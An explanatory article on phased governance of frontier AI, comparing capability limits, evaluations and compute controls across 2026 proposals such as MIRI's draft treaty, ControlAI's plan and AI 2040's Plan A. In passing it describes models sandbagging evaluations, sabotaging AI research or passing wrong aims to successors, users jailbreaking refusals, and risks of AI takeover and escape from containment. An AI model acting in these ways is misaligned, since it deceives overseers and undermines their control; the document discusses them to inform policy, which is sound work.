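# Phased governance of frontier AI: the order of capability limits, evaluations and compute controls

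## What phased governance of frontier AI is

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development in steps. Companies would first disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean, who write for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. They would use that year to put a more durable regime in place.

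Phased governance introduces rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies developing them) in steps, so that early measures prepare for later ones, trigger them or are replaced by them. Each phase has its own obligations and lasts until a date, a threshold or a decision ends it. In Larsen and Dean's programme, disclosures prepare for the shift of computing power, because without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it had shifted any.

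Much of the debate in 2026 is about pacing, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability appear in a given jurisdiction. But a phased programme does not have to include pacing. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to publish their safety practices but does not regulate the speed of development. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, nonetheless treat the law as the first step of a longer programme, because the evidence it produces should inform later policies.

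### Three instruments and what each needs

A capability limit forbids developing or using AI systems above a stated level of ability. It acts on the system itself, so regulators need some way of saying how capable a system is. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested on 30 November 2026 that the industry use perplexity for this, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

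$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better prediction.

The logarithm of perplexity is the "cross-entropy loss" that researchers use to forecast the returns to larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that this loss falls reliably as data and computation grow, and that it tracks practical ability reasonably well, though models occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted. The loss is therefore a decent general measure of ability but an indirect guide to any particular danger. It also depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. Caputo's main worry was that companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use to make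 models more capable. That worry presumably applies here too, because a test of text prediction would miss much of that gain.

The AI Futures Project prefers a broader score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with some tests kept private. Companies might train their models to underperform on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the relevant tasks and checking for hidden ability. It also offers two rules that need much less measurement. One would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The other is a complete temporary halt, which the group believes the US government could already require with little preparation.

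An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. It forbids nothing by itself, but its result determines which rules apply to the system. Evaluators need access to a company's models, including unreleased ones it uses internally, because those may be helping to build their successors. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation that would give independent evaluators inside AI companies "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported.

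Access does not settle what a result means. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, point out that changing the wording of a test can change the result significantly, and that nobody can list in advance every dangerous ability worth testing for. They also report an asymmetry. A model that fails a test of, say, biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. (The first half holds only if the model was trying.)

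A compute control is a rule on the chips or computing power ("compute") that companies use for AI. It can be a reporting duty, a cap, an export restriction or monitoring. Chips are easier to regulate than abilities because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but a cap still requires an account of how many chips a company has and what they are used for. Larsen and Dean describe an account in which a company logs every job that runs on its chips, converts different chip types into a common unit, sorts the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publishes the totals. In their example, reallocation cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share used for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. A rule on these shares is called a compute allocation rule. The sorting is the weak point, and Larsen and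 Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research.

Export restrictions require tracking chips after they are sold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Settling such allegations requires knowing where the chips went.

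Many rules refer to the computation that went into a model instead of the chips that did the work. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total for a training run measures its scale. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of pieces of text in training, and the product by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text this gives

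$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act has one at $10^{25}$ FLOP, just above the model in the example. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one at $10^{26}$. That order also covered data centres theoretically able to perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. A centre running at that rate would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about twelve days. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill by US Representative Lori Trahan, also used $10^{26}$. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill added heavier duties for developers with \$50 million in revenue and \$1 billion in AI spending over three years. The international proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review set their lowest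 thresholds between $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP.

These thresholds work as a first filter. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, so a threshold identifies the models that deserve a closer look without showing that any of them is dangerous. Thresholds also become outdated, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation.

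The order of the instruments matters because they depend on one another. A capability limit relies on evaluators' measurements. Evaluators see only the models that companies show them, and tracking chips is one way to detect a large undeclared training run. A compute cap limits an input, so regulators need capability measurements to tell whether the cap is slowing the growth of capabilities. All three instruments also need verification, a way for others to check that a party follows a rule. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) applies the term to claims about training runs, safety testing, evaluation results and the use of a system after training.

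### How one phase gives way to the next

The simplest way to end a phase is to set a calendar date. The six companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary US safety pledge, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that creates a new obligation when it is met. Under the trigger in OpenAI's November proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build systems beyond each capability threshold.

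A programme can also let an official decide when a control takes effect. The FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

Finally, the parties can renegotiate. Scholefield and colleagues cite a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which the member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold.

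A fixed date makes the start of the next obligation predictable, but nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. A trigger follows the technology more closely, but someone has to measure the condition and be willing to report that a system has met it. Leaving the decision to an official works well when something unexpected happens, provided the official wants to act. Renegotiation requires the consent of parties whose interests may have diverged since they signed.

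Legislators often combine different ways of deciding when a rule applies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would give the Commerce Secretary power to halt a model almost immediately but would delay most other measures for 18 months. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold and also lets the European Commission designate a model by its own decision.

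### Collingridge's dilemma and four kinds of lock-in

The usual reason for not adopting the final rules at once goes back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that early in the life of a technology, a society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. By the time a technology's effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can discover to be mistaken and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to remove the difficulty.

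Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI that is nearly the same as Collingridge's dilemma. A government that responds too early may entrench ineffective policies, and one that delays may leave society exposed to serious risks. Collingridge's account concerns technology becoming hard to change, while Ziosi and colleagues also worry that the rules will. Phased governance tries to address both worries by acting early with measures designed to be revised, and it succeeds only if legislators are able to revise them.

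Lock-in occurs when an early choice becomes so hard to change that it persists after the reasons for it no longer apply. People in this debate use the word to mean at least four different things.

A rule or threshold can become locked in once companies have organised themselves around it and reopening the text seems more trouble than it is worth. Caputo gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which is worded to cover "models". That wording was reasonable when legislators drafted the Act, but it is awkward as "systems" and "agents" become significant sources of risk.

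An institution can become entrenched along with the staff, auditors and contractors who support it because their living depends on it. The FRONTIER bill seems aimed at a related problem, since it would require an annual report to Congress on whether the private organisations that verify AI companies remain independent of the industry.

A technology can become hard to undo once people have built and spread it. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), others can copy them, and nobody can recall every copy. Data centres are harder to move, but their owners have billions at stake in keeping them running.

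A distribution of power can also become locked in. A company or state with a long lead in AI could use that lead to resist rules or to write them. Amodei expresses this kind of worry in his November outline, where he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders express another in their post of the same day, where they fear that humanity might surrender control over its own future to the AI systems themselves.

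Rules and institutions lock in only after somebody creates them, but technology can spread and power can accumulate without legislation. A government that waits for better evidence therefore avoids fixing the wrong threshold, but by the time the evidence arrives, it may find that the models are everywhere or that their owners are too strong to regulate. Because waiting can also be hard to reverse, anyone who argues from lock-in has to specify whether they mean the lock-in of rules, institutions, technology or power.

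### Measures in place in early December 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. Providers of such models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, October 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Practice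 may since have gone further than the order. Hashim and colleagues wrote on 4 December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the White House Accord of 29 September as a single page in which six companies promise internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. The accord is also voluntary. Export controls on advanced chips are binding, and members of Congress were seeking stricter ones in the year-end defence bill. Three substantial bills on frontier AI (SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER) were before Congress in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models.

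The states have gone further. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish safety frameworks, in which each company describes how it manages severe risks. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also requires independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. None of the three laws caps a model's capability or a company's compute.

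California may change that. On 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), the state published recommendations for further legislation. Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they include emergency shutdown orders and legal authority to cap the compute a company uses to have AIs do AI research. The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

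China's binding rules mostly concern services offered to the public. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require some providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A comprehensive AI law had circulated since 2023 but was still a draft when Caputo wrote in January 2025.

### Where the positions part

Agreement that AI development needs restraint does not bring agreement on what to do first. Amodei's outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar answered the same evening, Common Dreams reported, that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do it. Others would build the means of monitoring chips before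 limiting anything, or would keep binding rules few until more is known. They part on five questions:

1. Can a limit on capability come before anyone is able to verify it?
2. Do dates and thresholds hold, so that the next phase begins when the programme says it will?
3. Do early measures become hard to change?
4. Does working in phases delay the measures that matter most?
5. How does a limit loosen or end, and who decides that it should?

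## The case for limiting development first

The argument for limiting AI development first is that waiting too long is harder to correct than limiting too tightly. Its supporters accept that the limit will be crude. A government that limits AI too tightly loses some benefits for a while but can then loosen the rule. If it waits too long, people may lose control of a system far more capable than they are, and may then be unable to correct the mistake.

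In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument about superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. They consider even that risk unacceptable because governments already take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

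The size of the possible loss does not settle the matter by itself. Suppose that a limit costs society $b$ a year in forgone benefits and lasts $t$ years, that a catastrophe would cost $L$, and that the limit lowers the probability of catastrophe by $\Delta p$. The limit is worth having if

$$\Delta p \cdot L > b\,t.$$

If the catastrophe is extinction, $L$ is enormous. But a limit that only postpones the danger has a $\Delta p$ close to zero, so its advocates must explain what people would do with the extra time. Scher and colleagues want the time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The AI Futures Project would also use it to make better rules. Regulators would learn to measure capabilities, and auditors would gain experience inside the companies. The government could then replace the crude limit with a finer one.

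One reason to limit development first is that an order to stop training new models can take effect sooner than a finer rule, since it requires no agreed measure of capability and no theory about which research is dangerous. *A Narrow Path*, by staff of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, adds that people cannot currently predict how intelligent an advanced AI will turn out to be. A rule that depends on testing the finished system could therefore take effect only after a dangerous system has been built.

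Waiting may also make a limit harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread and the bottlenecks in their supply to loosen. The AI Futures Project worries that a government that plans to act at some milestone may change its mind, or that people may argue about whether AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly argues that people should at least build the means to stop AI development in case stronger evidence of danger arrives. It says that anyone who rules out serious restraint has in effect decided that, if survival requires it, "our plan is to die". This is a good argument for building the means to stop, but it leaves open whether to use them now, and advocates of an early limit differ on that.

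### Limits meant to last for decades

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low, and the example model in the previous section would need nine times the upper one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for its R1 model and that OpenAI used about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

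Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think a threshold set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. The parties could change the thresholds later. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and its small size should make changes easier.

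The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about \$500,000 in 2025.) A short calculation shows how this rule supports the thresholds. Suppose that each chip performs $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, which is generous. To reach the prohibited amount, 16 chips would need

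$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about two years. They would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could thus evade the approval rule, but could hardly complete a prohibited run without linking several clusters together.

A cap on computation doesn't stop researchers from getting more out of each operation, so the coalition would restrict research too. It would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or could undermine the agreement's verification, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. These restrictions are the part of the draft that fits least well with the case for simple rules, because inspectors can count chips but would have to judge whether a mathematical idea contributes to frontier AI.

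Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once, and they set out a staged path towards it. Their draft would stop large training runs before anyone has shown which of them are dangerous, and in that sense it puts the limit first. Verification is part of the limit from the start, because the parties would not trust one another.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, asks countries to prohibit the development of AI that people cannot control before they build the international institutions meant to make the prohibition last. In "Phase 0: Safety", countries would immediately adopt national laws and create national institutions to prevent this development. ControlAI intends these measures to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the next phase, "Stability", countries would build international institutions so that the measures do not collapse because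 of rivalry between states or secret development. The last phase, "Flourishing", would begin once rogue superintelligence is no longer a threat and the international system is stable.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, described the report as a plan "for humanity to survive superintelligence" in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The plan's 20-year estimate is only as good as the assumption that dozens of governments will execute the plan correctly.

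Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping both the computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it afterward (inference). The inference cap closes a gap in MIRI's FLOP thresholds, which cover only training and so miss the gains from "reasoning" during use that worried Caputo.

Aguirre wants to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he associates with the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy. He would allow what *Keep The Future Human*, the proposal's website, calls "Tool AI". This includes systems with one or two of those properties, such as an auction bot that acts autonomously but handles only auctions, or a small language model that is general but not very capable. A compute cap can make the combination harder to achieve, but it cannot sort systems by these properties, so it will presumably also block some large tools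 that Aguirre would allow.

### A halt, then growth under a ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a programme called Plan A as a story. The group recommends the plan's policies and tries to predict their effects. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without the plan and in 2040 with it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

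*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race. Each country then declares its computing infrastructure, and the world pauses all new training. Data centres keep running existing models, and inspectors check that the chips do nothing else. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule of "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms so that governments can discuss a dangerous line of research and perhaps ban it. The companies keep their models' weights private, since anyone who obtained them could use them in a secret project.

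*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes what happens after the halt. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They put these systems to work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres, because the security might contain an AI of that ability but would not contain a superintelligence.

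According to Alexander, the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so the parties in Plan A begin with cruder methods and improve them during the halt. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the start as "a crude stopgap deal in a rush" that leads to a mature regime. No other programme on this scale so closely follows the pattern of setting a crude limit first and refining it later.

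The scenario allows training to resume on the assumption that any treaty will eventually break down, in the hope that the world will have solved alignment by then. It treats the alternative, a long halt called Plan S, with some sympathy. Resuming training is also dangerous, because the world would be full of data centres when the deal collapsed. The scenario's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, within reach of the other's forces, and each side would destroy its chips before letting the other capture them. It is hard to picture either government agreeing to this, but the idea shows how much has to be in place before an agreed limit can safely be loosened.

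### A domestic sequence in steps

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequence of measures for the United States to follow on its own. The week before, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support the development of tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and calls them tentative. In Plan A, an international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. The new proposals reverse that order, in the hope that domestic rules could grow into an international agreement.

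The government would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. It could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers, leaving any chips without customers idle. The pause would still allow a little progress, since companies might stockpile data for later training and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The group regards the pause as a stopgap and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

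Training would resume under a compute allocation rule. Each company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. The safety minimum would start lower, at perhaps 5 per cent, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on making models more capable. The government would raise it once the publication rules worked. For a company with 1,000,000 identical chips, the steps look like this:

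| Step | Outside customers | Published safety research | Left for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1,000,000, some perhaps idle | 0 | 0 |
| 70% and 5% minimums | at least 700,000 | at least 50,000 | at most 250,000 |
| 70% and 25% minimums | at least 700,000 | at least 250,000 | at most 50,000 |

The middle row shows a problem with the gradual start. While the safety minimum is only 5 per cent, a quarter of the company's chips remain available for capabilities research. To keep capabilities research at 50,000 chips, the government would have to set the customer minimum at 90 per cent and lower it as the safety minimum rose.

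In Larsen and Dean's example of compute reallocation, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in capabilities research. For this company that would be 640,000 chips, so the full minimums would cut capabilities research by about 92 per cent. The effective cut would be smaller, because safety research also produces ideas for better models. The AI Futures Project assumes that these ideas are worth another 5 per cent of the company's compute. If so, the company would progress as if it had 100,000 chips for capabilities research, a cut of about 84 per cent.

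Because so few chips would be left for capabilities research, a company could double that research by misreporting only 5 per cent of its fleet, for example by reporting 50,000 research chips as serving customers. The group would therefore place auditors inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would also agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems or train on their customers' data, because a friendly "customer" could otherwise do research for them. The minimums would still allow capabilities research to grow. If the company bought another million chips, it could use 100,000 for capabilities research.

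The publication rule is meant to spare auditors from separating safety research from capabilities research, which the group expects regulators to find very difficult. A company that used its safety chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. But the rule would also give the company a reason to keep its best code out of safety experiments, and research on second-rate code may reveal less about the models that matter. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold particular details, but the group is unsure how much secrecy to allow.

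Instead of these minimums, the government could forbid companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. This would hinder researchers little if AI were improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would be almost as good as the newest one. But if AI systems had begun to accelerate their own development, the newest models might be far better than those nine months old, and the delay would matter a great deal. People who doubt that such an acceleration will happen should therefore expect the rule to have little effect on research.

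The nine-month rule would also probably let the public use a model before the company used it to build a successor. If a model were inclined to sabotage AI research, or to train its successor to share its aims, the rule would delay its opportunity to do so. Auditors would have to decide when an AI system was "assisting" with AI research, but the group thinks they could learn to do this.

The last step in the sequence is a limit on risk. The government would appoint several independent organisations and give them access to each frontier company. These organisations would estimate the probability that the company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The company would have to keep the weighted average of the estimates below a maximum, for example 1 per cent per month.

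The AI Futures Project derives that figure from an illustration. Suppose that at full speed it takes eighteen months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Suppose also that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, this gives an average of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. The arithmetic holds if the risks are independent and the period stays at eighteen months, since three companies then operate for 54 company-months in total:

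$$1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 0.42.$$

But slowing development lengthens the period. Over three years, the same monthly maximum would permit a total risk of about 66 per cent, so the government would have to lower the maximum as the slowdown continued. The group acknowledges that 1 per cent is an enormous risk and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It also thinks companies might find even 1 per cent extremely hard to achieve.

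### Why the best rule comes last

The AI Futures Project considers the risk maximum the best of its four options if the government implements it well, because it limits risk directly. A fixed share of compute gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful for alignment research. A risk maximum would also reward specific precautions. For example, a company that caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, whereas an allocation rule would let the company keep using it as long as its chip shares were right.

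However, to assess risk, the government would first need competent assessors and a method for estimating risks that have never materialised. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe. A hostile official could use the estimates to punish a company he disliked, and nobody could prove that a judgement was biased. Shares of compute are harder to abuse because they apply to every company equally, and a bribed official who ignored a violation would be easier to catch. The group also fears that badly run risk assessment could displace rules that are harder to game.

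The order of the rules therefore depends on how soon each could work, and the early ones allow time to prepare the risk maximum. But the risk maximum, the rule best suited to the most dangerous period, is also the one most likely to be unfinished when that period begins.

The group's members disagree about whether the full sequence should start immediately. They are confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can roughly automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think aggressive pacing would clearly be good today, while others consider it neutral or only weakly good. They all support an immediate trial of moderate pacing.

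### Forgone benefits, state power and rivals

Any effective limit delays the good that more capable AI would do. IFP, a think tank that promotes scientific and technological progress, mentions faster economic growth and new cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo such benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they accept this to avoid what they see as a much greater danger. Aguirre disputes the size of the loss, because he thinks Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

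The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown to leave room for rapid economic growth. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, note that the economy in Plan A still roughly doubles every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026), who favours rapid growth, finds the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one.

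The reply depends on the premise that AI will soon be transformative. Alexander concedes in his post that if AI is only going to produce a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters. In that case, an early limit would forgo fewer benefits than its critics fear, but it would also prevent much less harm.

Critics also worry about the power that a limit would give governments. Enforcing MIRI's draft would require inspectors in data centres and legal bans on research. Scher and colleagues accept that the draft creates some routes to authoritarian rule, but they believe that the present course creates more. *AI 2040* gives a reason to think so. If the race continues and somebody manages to control superintelligence, a handful of people, or a single person, could end up commanding the only such systems in the world.

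That reply is more convincing for a limit on chips than for a limit on research. A government can apply a compute cap to every company in the same way, but to limit research it has to choose which ideas to forbid, which gives officials much more discretion. Alexander makes a related point about a long halt. As chips and algorithms improve, it becomes possible to train a dangerous AI on modest hardware, and stopping this entirely might require measures that look authoritarian. He therefore argues for a deal that achieves its purpose within a decade or two.

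Some rivals might cheat on an agreement to stop. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and Alexander reports that, by the group's calculation, a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A reply posted under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. These figures come from the group's own modelling, and Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that the group still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

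Other rivals might never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They conclude a halt has to cover all countries. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. It proposes that the United States slow down during that year. China might choose to slow down as well, and American companies could improve their security. Without better security, China may steal the most capable models soon after they exist. If China were about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again.

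The two groups disagree more about how much a year would help than about the length of the American lead. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-used year could substantially reduce the risk, while Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take decades.

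## The case for evaluating first and limiting at a threshold

The members of the AI Futures Project agree more about when aggressive pacing would be needed than about whether to begin it now. People who want to evaluate first would base policy on that kind of agreement. Governments and companies would decide now what would justify a limit, test for it, and impose the limit only if they find it.

The usual form is an if-then commitment, a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, set it out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argues that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can sign the same commitment, because it will bring in safeguards soon if dangerous AI arrives next year and require little beyond some testing if it never does.

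Suppose again that a limit costs society $b$ a year and lasts $t$ years. An immediate limit costs $bt$ whatever happens. If testing costs $e$ and the dangerous capability appears with probability $q$, a conditional limit has an expected cost of $e + qbt$. A sceptic who puts $q$ at 5 per cent expects to pay for the tests and a twentieth of the limit. But tests can fail. If $m$ is the probability that the danger goes undetected, or that nobody acts on it in time, and $L$ is the cost of a catastrophe, then waiting is the better choice only if

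$$e + qbt + qmL < bt.$$

This assumes a limit removes the danger while it is in force. Much of the disagreement with people who would limit first is about $m$. If the catastrophe is extinction, even a small chance of missing it can outweigh years of forgone benefits. Karnofsky concedes that the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who consider the risk huge and imminent.

A conditional limit also takes effect early if progress jumps and never if it stalls. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* notes that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared worrying about extinction from AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. It replies that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might lead to artificial general intelligence within a few months of training. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty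 in that time, so they would need to agree on one beforehand.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

A complete commitment names a capability, a test that detects it, a safeguard, a consequence if the safeguard is missing, and someone to decide whether the condition holds. Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The fear is that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser, which would let far more people make such weapons. With the figures from his notes filled in, the commitment would read roughly like this:

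> Suppose a malicious person with a college education, \$50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, would have more than a 10 per cent chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon with a model's help. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting that help, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both must not deploy or even keep the model.

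Karnofsky calls the capability a "tripwire". The tripwire describes what people could do with the model, which is what matters, but no simple test can measure that. In the ideal experiment, researchers would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. That would be too dangerous to run. Researchers could run a safer version in which the novices work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, though this would still be slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the AI over a chat service, find out where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

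The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Again, a poor score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability than a good score is that the model has it. Because these tests are easier than making a weapon, a commitment can include a buffer by requiring safeguards once the results suggest that the capability is near. Testers also have to get the best performance they can out of the model, since better prompts, extra tools or further training might reveal abilities that a casual test would miss.

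The example requires safeguards against both misuse by users and theft of the model's weights, because neither safeguard is enough alone. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" a model by phrasing a request so that it answers anyway. Even a jailbreak-proof model would be unsafe if stolen, because anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training. A specialist team tests the first safeguard by trying to break it, and approves it only if the attempt fails. For the second, companies have used guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on the security needed against different kinds of attacker. The same reasoning supports a rule against publishing the weights of a model with the tripwire capability, although Karnofsky leaves open whether the benefits of open models would sometimes outweigh the risk.

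A developer without the required safeguards has to wait. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, since the example forbids even storing a finished model without protection. A voluntary commitment may also contain an escape clause that lets a company abandon its promise if a competitor that made no such promise is close to building more capable models. The clause keeps careful companies from falling behind, but it also means that one careless competitor can free all the others from their commitments.

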